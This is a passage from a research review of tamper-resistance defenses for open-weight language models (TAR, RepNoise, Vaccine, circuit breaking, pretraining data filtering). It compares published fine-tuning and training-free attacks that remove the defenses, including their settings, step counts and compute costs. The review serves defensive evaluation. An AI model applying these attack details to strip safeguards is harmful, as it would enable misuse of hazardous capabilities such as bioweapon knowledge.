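TAR lowered the worst-case score more than Triplet did, but this advantage also shrank between versions, from 0.21 to 0.12. In the latest results, TAR's worst-case score is still high, at about 0.76. The effect is much larger with the smaller grader, where the average is 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model.

TAR does provide some resistance. After deliberate attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. None of the other four defenses noticeably raised the refusal rate. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Guessing alone would score roughly 10%, since the questions have up to ten options.

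Hossain and colleagues checked whether the automatic scoring was unfair to TAR. The TAR model gave no letter in 22% of its answers, often writing out the text of an option instead. When another language model graded the full answers, TAR's score rose to 24%, still far below the 40% or more that the other four defenses kept.

The low starting score also makes TAR's worst case less certain. A tenth of 18% is under two percentage points, which is about the sampling error on 560 questions. A few unlucky answers could therefore push a successful attack on TAR past the limit. The search also leaves out warmup length, the setting that mattered most when Qi and colleagues attacked TAR. Both problems could make TAR look more resistant than it is.

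### Rebuilding the defenses

Released checkpoints let researchers test exactly what the developers built, but researchers can then compare defenses only on the few models the developers chose. Hossain and colleagues wrote their own versions of seven defenses, including TAR, Triplet, Booster and SDD, so they could apply them to other models. They first checked whether each version had the expected effect, and the results varied widely.

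Booster passed its check, with their Booster version of Llama 2 7B scoring 0.03 on StrongREJECT after a LoRA attack, compared with 0.18 for the undefended model. The attack was weak, so the result confirms that the method works but provides little evidence of its durability. Their version of TAR had a much smaller effect. It averaged 0.717 over five attacks from the original paper, compared with 0.760 without the defense, consistent with the weak results that Tamirisa and colleagues reported for their own refusal version.

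SDD had little effect at its published learning rate, so the researchers used one 40 times as high. The defense then withstood training on 10 harmful examples. With 50 or 100 examples, the model's general ability fell, which is what SDD is designed to cause.

They found no benefit from RSN-Tune, which tries to preserve refusals during harmless fine-tuning by adjusting only the neurons that seem to matter for safety. The original code also produced no improvement, so an error in their own version is unlikely to explain the result.

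Two other methods seriously damaged the model before any attack. T-Vaccine is a variant of Vaccine that protects selected layers, and CTRL rewrites the training data into text that is more predictable to the model. Both reduced the MMLU-Pro score of the Llama 3 8B models from about 40% to 8%, slightly below the score expected from guessing. For CTRL, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage, so the rewriting was probably not the cause. The T-Vaccine paper measured capability only after training the model for a particular task, which might have hidden how poorly the model did without that training.

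### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM are designed to resist fine-tuning, but an attacker who holds the weights can also use methods that involve no training. Kuo and colleagues tested both defenses with such methods, and the rate of harmful answers rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and test. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the strongest single method raised SEAM's rate to 73% on BeaverTails and to 96% and 93% on AdvBench and HarmBench, two other collections of harmful requests. TAR's rates were lower, at 26%, 62% and 33%, although it had answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack. Without a defense, the rates were between 85% and 97%. TAR again resisted attacks better than SEAM, but its model was less capable, scoring 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model.

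Kuo and colleagues' exact figures for TAR warrant some caution. A second table gives TAR's HarmBench rate as 77% instead of 33%, although they describe the search as the same. They also count a request as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the attack worked on it. When they chose a single version in advance, the BeaverTails rate was still 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR. Breaking TAR this way therefore takes more tries, which matters less to an attacker who can easily run many versions.

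### Where the rankings agree and where they differ

All three studies found that no defense reliably protects a model against someone who can change its weights. They also agree about TAR, although they used different versions of it and different tests:

| Study | Measure after attack | Undefended | TAR | Capability before attack | Undefended | TAR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Che and colleagues | WMDP, best tampering attack | 71% | 36% | MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
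| Hossain and colleagues | StrongREJECT, worst case | 0.88 | 0.76 | MMLU-Pro | 45% | 18% |
| Kuo and colleagues | Harmful answers on BeaverTails, no training | 85% | 26% | MMLU | 68.0% | 47.4% |

In each study, TAR resisted attacks better than most other defenses, but the model lost a large share of its ability. The results are not fully independent, because Stephen Casper worked on the first two studies and *TamperBench* took its harmful fine-tuning attacks from Che and colleagues. But Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models and found the same pattern.

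The studies' results differ most clearly for RR. Che and colleagues rank it first by unlearning score, while in *TamperBench* it refuses about as rarely after deliberate attacks as the undefended model does. The results differ because the unlearning score is measured before any attack. In Che and colleagues' own tests, RR lost nearly all of its protection after attacks.

In a separate fine-tuning test, Kuo and colleagues found that the undefended model gave harmful answers 76.6% of the time. RepNoise lowered this only to 75.8%, SEAM to 73.4% and Booster to 71.8%, while Vaccine lowered it to 56.8% and TAR to 50.4%. Differences in the attack probably explain why Rosati and colleagues had found that Vaccine gave no protection. They used purely harmful data, while Kuo and colleagues used data that was 90% harmless, the kind of mixture Huang and colleagues had designed Vaccine for.

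The attack data cannot explain the ranking of Vaccine and Booster so easily. Huang and colleagues also used mostly harmless data and reported that Booster protected better than Vaccine, but Kuo and colleagues found the reverse. Kuo and colleagues used a newer Llama model and trained the defenses themselves, so the model, the training settings or both could explain the difference.

How researchers count harmful answers can affect the results as much as which defense they test. In the main comparison by Kuo and colleagues, the no-training attack succeeded on 26% of BeaverTails requests against TAR. With a different judge and setup, they report 83% for TAR and 98% for SEAM. TAR resists the attack better than SEAM in both cases, but the second results give little reason to prefer it, given that it also reduces the model's capability.

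The ranking of two defenses can also change with the model. On a Gemma model with one billion weights, the same kind of attack succeeded 76% of the time against TAR and 80% against SEAM, so TAR's large advantage on Llama 3.1 8B nearly disappeared. SEAM did better on a small Qwen model, where the attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 26% against TAR. Che and colleagues tested only versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, and all five released defenses in *TamperBench* are also versions of that model. Their rankings may not hold for other models.

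## Tests of models trained on filtered data

The defenses discussed so far all start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. Data filtering removes the material before pretraining, so the model never learns it. Of all the tamper-resistance claims, the claim for data filtering has held up best, although very few outside researchers have tested it on language models. The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, first published in August 2025.

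### How the filtering worked

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. One model, the baseline, learned from the full data and the others from filtered versions. The filter has up to two stages:

1. A program looks for terms from a blocklist, which another language model had drawn up from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass this stage.
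2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and decides which to remove. It is meant to rescue harmless text, such as advice to cover a cough so as not to spread pathogens.

The strong filter removes every flagged document without using the classifier. It removes 8.42% of the main pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase of high-quality text. The weak filter uses the classifier in the final phase and removes 4.96% of the documents there. Filtering takes less than 1% of the computation used for training.

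The researchers also had to revise the WMDP biology test, because they found that a model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, with 1,076 questions, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, without showing it the options side by side.

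Before any attack, the filtered models scored at chance on this second test, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in other subjects. Circuit breaking, the post-training method they used for comparison, did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the second test.

### What the filtered models withstood

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on scientific papers about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They ran the attack twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than the models with circuit breaking, by more than a factor of ten according to the paper. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* repeats that ratio.

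The tenfold ratio depends on which defense is used for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking because they regarded it as the most tamper-resistant method in the tests by Che and colleagues, but it lost nearly all of its protection in those tests, while RMU and TAR kept more. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute to train and damages the model's general ability. That is a fair reason, but a tenfold advantage over circuit breaking is a weaker claim than a tenfold advantage over any defense applied after training.

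"Resistant up to 10,000 steps" also does not mean that the models had regained none of the filtered knowledge by the end. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as taking up to 10,000 steps to restore what filtering had removed.

In the most informative test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on harmless Wikipedia text for more than 10,000 steps, and the filtered models' hazardous-knowledge scores did not change. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking. In earlier tests, ten harmless biology texts had been enough to undo RMU, which only hid the knowledge. The Wikipedia result fits the claim that the filtered models had no hidden hazardous knowledge to uncover, though Wikipedia articles are less related to that knowledge than the biology texts that Qi and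 colleagues and Łucki and colleagues used.

### Limits reported by the developers

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another language model and tested filtered models on them with and without a passage containing the answer. The models did well when given the passage. A search tool connected to a filtered model can therefore supply the information that filtering removed. Adding circuit breaking stopped a filtered model from using the passage, but no combination of defenses worked when the attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

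Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect this is because scientific facts are precise and appear in few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a readiness to comply from almost any text. If they are right, filtering cannot replace refusal training or make it durable.

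The experiments cover only one model size and one subject, and they don't include chat training. The baseline was also weak. The researchers stopped training it once it reached 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, where Llama 3 8B Instruct scores about 70%. A stronger model might be better at inferring missing facts from what it knows, and nobody has tested that at the scale of current open-weight models.

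O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much. Anyone who can run 100 steps has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the difficulty of collecting good training text, and point to the high cost of building WMDP. But they do not know how closely an attack's success depends on the effort put into its data, which is the main uncertainty about how much protection filtering offers in practice.

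### Why missing knowledge should cost more to restore

Suppose a model has learned 1,000 hazardous facts and a defense uses one mechanism to suppress them all, such as scrambling the activations whenever a dangerous word appears. An attacker who disables the mechanism recovers all 1,000 facts at once. Training on ten examples may be enough to do this, even if they contain none of the facts. If filtering kept the model from learning the facts in the first place, training on ten examples adds roughly what those examples contain, and the attacker has to find, check and train on material that covers the rest.

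The effort needed to restore hidden knowledge depends on how hard the defense is to disable, while for missing knowledge it depends on how much the model has to learn. Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays are an example of missing knowledge, since learning most of them barely helped the model with the rest.

The argument supports the claim that filtering makes dangerous capabilities harder to acquire, but not that it makes them impossible to acquire, because a model can still learn them through further training on the missing material. In a University of Oxford press release (2025), Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", which is too strong if taken literally.

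The argument also depends on facts being independent, as the invented birthdays are. Facts in real subjects are related, so a model that understands general biology may need to learn only a little more to answer questions about a neighboring topic, much as a trained biologist learns a new technique faster than a beginner does.

### An outside retest of the released models

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the only outside retest of the Deep Ignorance models so far. Domenic Rosati, who also led the work on RepNoise, did not work on *Deep Ignorance*, though he and Casper both worked on the study by Che and colleagues.

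The paper attacks the step from "the information is absent" to "recovery will be slow". Its simplest counterexample is a model with a single weight, $a$. The input $X$ is either $-1$ or $1$, the correct answer is $X$ itself, and the model outputs $aX$. If $a$ starts at 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. One training step at a learning rate of 1 nevertheless solves the task:

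$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2, \qquad a_1 = a_0 - L'(a_0) = 0 - (-1) = 1$$

The model had no information about the answer, but it was missing only one number. Missing information alone therefore cannot guarantee slow recovery. Such a guarantee also requires a limit on how quickly training can change the model.

A second argument starts from the fact that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. If a model multiplies two of its weights, doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, but a small change to either weight now has a different effect. Two models can therefore give identical answers but learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues converted the released models into equivalent forms, which takes very little computation and no data. They then trained the converted models on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, with three seeds each.

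| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, faster-learning form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower-learning form | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for the form of the weights. Their results support a narrower conclusion. The filtered model caught up on the questions it trained on, but it could have done so partly by memorizing them. On held-out questions, the gap shrank from about 15 points to 6. With three seeds and standard deviations of 2 to 5 points, it is hard to say whether the remaining gap is real.

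The main comparison also gives the faster form only to the filtered model. By the paper's own reasoning, a fair test would use each model in its fastest form, because an attacker would. Training for 293 steps on test questions is a very different attack from training for 10,000 steps on scientific papers. The retest shows that the measured advantage of filtering depends partly on an arbitrary choice that an attacker can change with almost no effort, but it doesn't show that the advantage is zero.

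Other work on filtered language models provides less evidence about tampering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, and useful capabilities were unaffected, but these results describe the model before any attack. O'Brien and colleagues note that several large developers have publicly said they filter their data, but that none has described precisely what it removed or how it judged the outcome.

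### Filtered protein models

A much larger set of experiments tested models trained on protein sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings, and researchers use such models to estimate, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and several have filtered viral data out of the training data as a safeguard.

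Maiwald and colleagues, from AISI, Oxford and other institutions, trained their own models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. None of them worked on *Deep Ignorance*, although AISI took part in both projects. Their filters ranged from one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data, to one that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%. For each filtered model, they had an unfiltered model of the same size as a control, which most tests of filtered biological models lack.

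Filtering mainly affected predictions on viral proteins. In the model with 650 million weights, the widest filter raised the prediction loss on these proteins by 0.161, so the model gave the correct letter about 15% less probability. The narrowest filter removed only a small fraction as much data but still raised the loss by 0.102. On other proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, or less than 1% in probability.

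However, among virus families with at least 20 test sequences, a single family accounted for about three quarters of the prediction ability lost in the largest model with a viral filter. It was also the only family with a clear loss in predicting the effects of mutations. Models with fewer than 650 million weights showed no significant loss on mutations. An average over all viruses is therefore a poor guide to how well the filter works against a particular one.

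As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered ones improved steadily at predicting viral mutations, while the filtered ones improved only 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models improved almost exactly as much as the unfiltered ones. This is encouraging for filtering because, with most safeguards, the worry is that more capable models will get around them.

But when Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the withheld viral proteins, average performance returned to the level of the unfiltered models within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. Retraining the largest model cost the most, between $47 and $79 in rented computing time. Retraining the model with 650 million weights cost about $15, and the smallest models recovered before the first measurement. The retrained models became slightly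 worse at other proteins, by about 1% to 3% in probability for the model with 650 million weights.

Maiwald and colleagues call filtering moderately effective but "not durable against fine-tuning with modest computational resources and access to relevant data". They trained each model with only one seed and tested a single design. They tried only full retraining, so attacks that need fewer resources may exist. Their scores measure how well a model predicts, and no established method converts that into a risk of harm.

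In one of their experiments, training a filtered model on mutation data from non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of its original gap on viral proteins. The model had evidently lost some general skill as well as facts about viruses, and permitted data could restore that skill. An unfiltered model given the same training stayed clearly ahead, so the rest of the gap depended on the withheld proteins.

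### Why small biological models may differ from language models

In both cases, the estimated computing cost of an attack is below $100. The two kinds of model differ more in how easily an attacker can get the training data. Protein sequences sit in public databases in a uniform format. Maiwald and colleagues exclude the cost of collecting them from their estimate, which they consider reasonable for proteins, but they warn that it may not be for other kinds of data. An attacker retraining a language model needs a large body of accurate text on the right subject, and some of the practical knowledge may never have been written down.

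Protein models and language models also have different tasks. A protein model has to predict well on average across sequences that evolution has made similar to one another, so each training example helps it predict many others. The facts a language model needs for a multistep task may have much less in common.

The effect of model size is harder to assess. In the protein experiments, the compute needed for recovery rose with every increase in size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Part of that rise occurs simply because each training step takes more compute in a larger model. The larger models also needed a larger share of their original training data to recover the ability to predict hidden letters, but Maiwald and colleagues note that Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found no such increase in language models of up to 1.8 billion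 weights.

Another outside test examined Evo 2, a model that reads DNA, whose developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025) report that 50 steps of further training, which took less than an hour on one processor, restored a targeted capability in the version with seven billion weights. The improvement extended beyond the material they trained on, as one would expect if biological sequences share much of their structure. They also found signs of the filtered knowledge in the model's internal activations before any retraining, so in some cases it may never have been fully absent. It is unclear how much the filter had removed, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

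GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse biological models but does not block them. It also warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards, which would weaken any protection that now comes from their lack of programming skill.

### Adding suppression to filtering

Some developers are trying to make filtered models even harder to retrain on the unwanted knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternate between ordinary pretraining on filtered text and steps that suppress the unwanted knowledge, using medical text as a harmless stand-in. They confirm that filtering resists retraining better than unlearning applied afterwards. When they added suppression to a model with one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone to match an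 unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

If that result holds, it supports part of Rosati and colleagues' argument. Neither model had learned to predict medical text well, yet one was far slower to learn it, so the amount of training needed for recovery must depend on more than how much knowledge is missing. But the developers ran these tests on their own method. TAR also looked very slow to retrain until Qi and colleagues changed the learning rate schedule, and a defense that works by making early training difficult could have the same weakness.

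## How many steps and how much compute each defense withstood

An attacker who holds the weights can keep training, so a defense that survives 1,000 steps may fail at 3,000. To find out how much this matters, Zloczower and colleagues ran one ordinary attack for much longer than most developers do and measured the model repeatedly throughout.

Researchers applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, SAM-based unlearning, CTRAP and SDD) to Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr 7B. They attacked each defended model with LoRA fine-tuning at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the four undefended models the same way. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful answers from the BeaverTails dataset, or 3,375 steps in batches of eight.

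The researchers saved 21 checkpoints per run, close together at first and then further apart. At each checkpoint, they used the StrongREJECT grader to score the model's answers to 1,000 harmful questions that were not in the attack data. They also measured capability as the average accuracy on 600 questions from MMLU and three other multiple-choice tests. Each run therefore produced one curve for harmfulness and one for capability.

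This design follows advice from earlier work on adversarial attacks, which recommends plotting an attack's success rate against its number of steps and checking that doubling the steps doesn't change the success rate. The same work notes that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

### How far harmfulness rose

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defenses made almost no difference after three passes. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

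The defenses were less uniformly weak than the count of 72 out of 72 makes them look. Score increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, and a model whose score rises by 0.022 has kept nearly all of its protection.

The extra length also probably wasn't why most of the defenses failed. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. One pass is 1,125 steps, slightly fewer than the longest attack in the main RepNoise tests, so many of these defenses were already failing under an attack of conventional length.

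Vaccine and Booster may have done better in their developers' tests because of the type of data used. Huang and colleagues tested them on mostly harmless examples, whereas every example in this attack was harmful. The curves cover only this attack, so they don't show that the developers would have found the same failure by running their own tests for longer.

### Where the defenses held or the model broke down

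VAA on Zephyr was the clear exception. The model's harmfulness score stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate and checkpoint. But the defense itself lowered the model's capability score by more than a third before the attack, from 0.664 to 0.425, and the score fell to 0.378 after the attack at the highest learning rate.

VAA behaved differently on Qwen3. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly chance level. The attacker would have done better to stop early and keep an intermediate checkpoint, although the model lost capability at every learning rate.

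CTRAP is supposed to ruin a model that someone trains on harmful data. On Zephyr at the highest rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. The harmful model lost about 13% of its capability but was still usable. That loss is slightly more than the 10% *TamperBench* allows, though *TamperBench* measures capability with a different test.

With Vaccine on Llama 2, by contrast, the attack at the highest rate raised harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and also raised capability, from 0.451 to 0.537. Perhaps the attack repaired some damage from the defense training.

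### Limits of the 72 runs

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single seed, so a different order of examples might have changed individual results, as it did for RepNoise and TAR. They used one dataset and repeated it in the same order on every pass, so the longer attack trained the model on the same answers more times without adding new ones. VAA's defense of Zephyr could also fail after a fourth pass or with new data.

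The six defenses cover three of the four loss templates into which the study sorts fifteen defenses, and they do not include RepNoise or TAR. SAM-based unlearning was originally used to remove hazardous biology knowledge. The researchers adapted it to suppress harmful answers, so its results here are little evidence of how well it works for its original use. They searched for good defense settings for Vaccine, VAA, SDD and SAM-based unlearning, but used the last checkpoint of the training run for Booster and CTRAP, which may have put those two at a disadvantage.

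The curves are also a poor measure of the minimum training an attacker needs. The learning rate rises for the first 337 steps, and 15 of the 21 checkpoints fall within that period. The first 104 steps, where one of those checkpoints falls, are equivalent to only about 16 steps at the full rate. An attacker who planned a short run would use a shorter warmup and could get further in the same 104 steps.

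### From steps to operations

To compare attacks on different models, it helps to convert steps into compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations. A common estimate for training is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. When the model reads a token, it uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The program then works backward through the network to find out how the loss depends on the activations and on the weights. Each of those calculations takes about as much work as the reading did, which adds four more.

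The longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* makes a convenient example. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens, so

$$C \approx 6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3.0 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

An Nvidia H100, a standard data-center processor for AI, can perform almost $10^{15}$ operations per second in the number format that most training uses, but real training programs reach only part of that. If the attack runs at 40% of the peak, or $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, it takes about 31,000 seconds, or 8.6 hours, on one H100. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the attack costs about $26. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of such an attack at about $50, which would fit a rate of 20% of the peak at the same rental price.

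Pretraining the same model took 550 billion tokens. By the same formula, that is $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or about 15,800 H100-hours and $47,000. The attack used about 1/1,800 of the pretraining compute. This ratio does not depend on assumptions about hardware or price, because it is the ratio of the two token counts.

Even the filtering took more compute than the attack. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% as many operations as training the model. That is about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly 15 times as many as the attack. The whole filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, but at 40% efficiency the classifier's operations would have taken only about 130 GPU-hours. An estimate based on operations can therefore be far from the GPU time actually used, though part of the gap here may come from the keyword search,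 which runs on CPUs.

### Checking the estimate against measured attacks

Qi and colleagues measured the operations in their attacks with a profiling tool, which gives an independent check on the formula. One of their 1,000-step attacks on TAR, in batches of 64, took $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations. If the texts averaged 256 tokens, the limit that Tamirisa and colleagues set for some of their biology data, the attack processed about 16 million tokens. For a model with eight billion parameters, the formula then gives $7.9 \times 10^{17}$ operations, about 10% below the measurement. This is closer than one should expect, because the average length is a guess and the tool counts only the main kinds of operation. Qi and colleagues treat their own figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

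With the same data, batch size and number of steps, the LoRA attack on TAR took $7.1 \times 10^{17}$ operations, compared with $8.9 \times 10^{17}$ for full training. LoRA mainly saves memory. It reduced compute by only 20%, even though it trains about half a percent as many parameters, because every example still has to run through the whole model.

### The budgets side by side

The table below compares the published claims with attacks by other researchers. Token counts for RepNoise and TAR are calculated from the measured operations using the formula above. Token counts for the tests by Zloczower and colleagues are upper limits because the training program cut off each example at 512 tokens. Times assume one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed.

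| Defense | Steps claimed | Steps in a successful independent attack | Tokens | Estimated compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| RepNoise | 1,250 | 2,500 on harmful answers | 2 million | $9.0 \times 10^{16}$ (4 minutes) | Qi and colleagues |
| RepNoise | 1,250 | About 50 on harmless examples | About 1 million | $3$ to $4 \times 10^{16}$ (under 2 minutes) | Qi and colleagues |
| TAR, biosecurity | Thousands, later hundreds | 1,000 on hazardous text | 18 million | $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ (37 minutes) | Qi and colleagues |
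| TAR, biosecurity | Thousands, later hundreds | 1,000 on harmless biology | 52 million | $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ (1.7 hours) | Qi and colleagues |
| TAR, chemical security and cybersecurity | Thousands, later hundreds | Unknown (models not released) | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| RMU | None | 30 on harmless biology | Unknown | Unknown | Łucki and colleagues |
| Six of eight unlearning methods | No common figure | 1, for a gain of over 25 points | Unknown | Unknown | Che and colleagues |
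| Vaccine, on Llama 3.1 | 50,000 on mostly harmless data | 3,375 or fewer | Up to 14 million | Up to $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ (28 minutes) | Zloczower and colleagues |
| VAA, Booster, SAM-based unlearning, CTRAP and SDD, on Llama 3.1 | No comparable figure | 3,375 or fewer | Up to 14 million | Up to $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ (28 minutes) | Zloczower and colleagues |
| VAA, on Zephyr | No comparable figure | None within 3,375 | Up to 14 million | Up to $6.0 \times 10^{17}$ (25 minutes) | Zloczower and colleagues |
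| Triplet | None against fine-tuning | 1,024 or fewer | Unknown | Unknown | Hossain and colleagues |
| Data filtering | 10,000 (300 million tokens, $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations) | 293, for a partial recovery | Unknown | Unknown | Rosati, Carbo and colleagues |

For RepNoise and the defenses on Llama 3.1, "successful" means that the harmfulness score came close to the undefended model's. For TAR and RMU, it means that most of the lost WMDP accuracy returned. Most of the step counts are full run lengths, so the safeguard may have failed earlier. But the counts leave out unsuccessful attempts, so they can also understate the total effort. The original attack code broke RepNoise in only one of five runs, and counting all five raises the first figure from four minutes to about 20.

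O'Brien and colleagues write that earlier methods struggled to resist more than a few dozen steps. They also write that attackers could undo these methods within several hundred. The table broadly supports this, though TAR withstood more than a few dozen steps. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack on it with five seeds, the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps every time and became unpredictable after that. At the measured speed, 500 steps take about 18 minutes on one H100.

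Even within those 500 steps, the protection was weaker than the first version of the TAR paper had suggested. The average WMDP biosecurity score was 31.3% after the original attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 steps, and 35.2% in the revised tests, which used 500-step attacks and working seeds. The retrained model and the slightly different set of attacks may account for part of this increase in recovered knowledge.

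TAR also took much more compute to apply than to remove. The defense training ran 750 simulated attacks of 64 steps each, or 48,000 attack steps, with the same batch size as most of the real attacks. If the texts were of similar length, the simulated attacks alone took about 48 times as much compute as the 1,000-step attack that defeated the model. Tamirisa and colleagues found that longer simulated attacks gave longer protection, so a developer could increase resistance by using more compute. But Zloczower and colleagues point out that a defense cannot rely on the developer using more compute than the attacker.

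An attacker can also afford to try many settings. *TamperBench* tries 40 combinations for each attack. Running the longest attack in the table, a full-length attack on a filtered model, 40 times would take about 345 H100-hours, or roughly $1,000 at the price assumed above. That is about 2% of the estimated cost of pretraining the model.

### Why step counts mislead

The number of tokens in an attack is the product of three settings:

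$$D = S \times B \times L$$

Here $S$ is the number of steps, $B$ the batch size and $L$ the average number of tokens per example. A claim that gives only $S$ leaves out two of the three. The amount of text in one step varied enormously between the tests:

| Attack | Steps | Examples per step | Tokens per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RepNoise, harmful answers | 2,500 | 4 | About 900 |
| Six defenses, harmful answers | 3,375 | 8 | Up to 4,096 |
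| TAR, hazardous text | 1,000 | 64 | About 18,000 |
| Data filtering, scientific papers | 10,000 | Not used in the estimate | About 30,000 |

The RepNoise attack ran for two and a half times as many steps as the attack on TAR, but the attack on TAR used about eight times as many tokens. The attack on the filtered models ran for about three times as many steps as the runs by Zloczower and colleagues and used at least 22 times as many tokens.

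Both 1,000-step attacks on TAR used batches of 64, but the one that trained on harmless biology took nearly three times as many operations as the other, apparently because its texts were longer.

Token counts can mislead too. Zloczower and colleagues count only the tokens in the answers that the model learns to produce, although it also has to process the questions. They warn that this count measures exposure to the training data, not compute. They don't report total GPU-hours because their timing records leave out some of the work.

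Two attacks that use the same amount of compute can differ in strength. The gentler learning rate schedule that reliably broke TAR used $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, the same as the original schedule, which sometimes failed. Forty epochs on a small dataset would use as many operations as one pass through a dataset 40 times as large, but would give the model far fewer facts to learn. This matters most for data filtering, where an attacker has to supply missing knowledge. Kuo and colleagues showed that some attacks on SEAM and TAR need no training steps, so a durability claim measured in steps does not apply to those attacks.

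Besides the steps and the batch size, a useful claim would therefore give the text length and the number of distinct examples.

### The budget OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss

OpenAI considered a much richer attacker before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialized data and a compute budget of "7 figures USD in GPU hours". This attacker can do a lot of further training but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, not a report of what OpenAI spent. For the biology training, the paper lists the data and tools but does not give the total number of steps, tokens or GPU-hours.

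At $3 an hour, $1 million buys about 330,000 H100-hours. That is almost 40,000 times the estimate for the longest attack on the filtered models, and about 21 times the estimate for pretraining one of them. An attacker with that much money would have no reason to remove the safeguards from a model with 6.9 billion weights, because they could afford to train a new one without them. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded such attackers from their claim for the same reason. A $1 million budget makes sense for gpt-oss because the version OpenAI tested, with about 120 billion weights, is far more expensive to replace.

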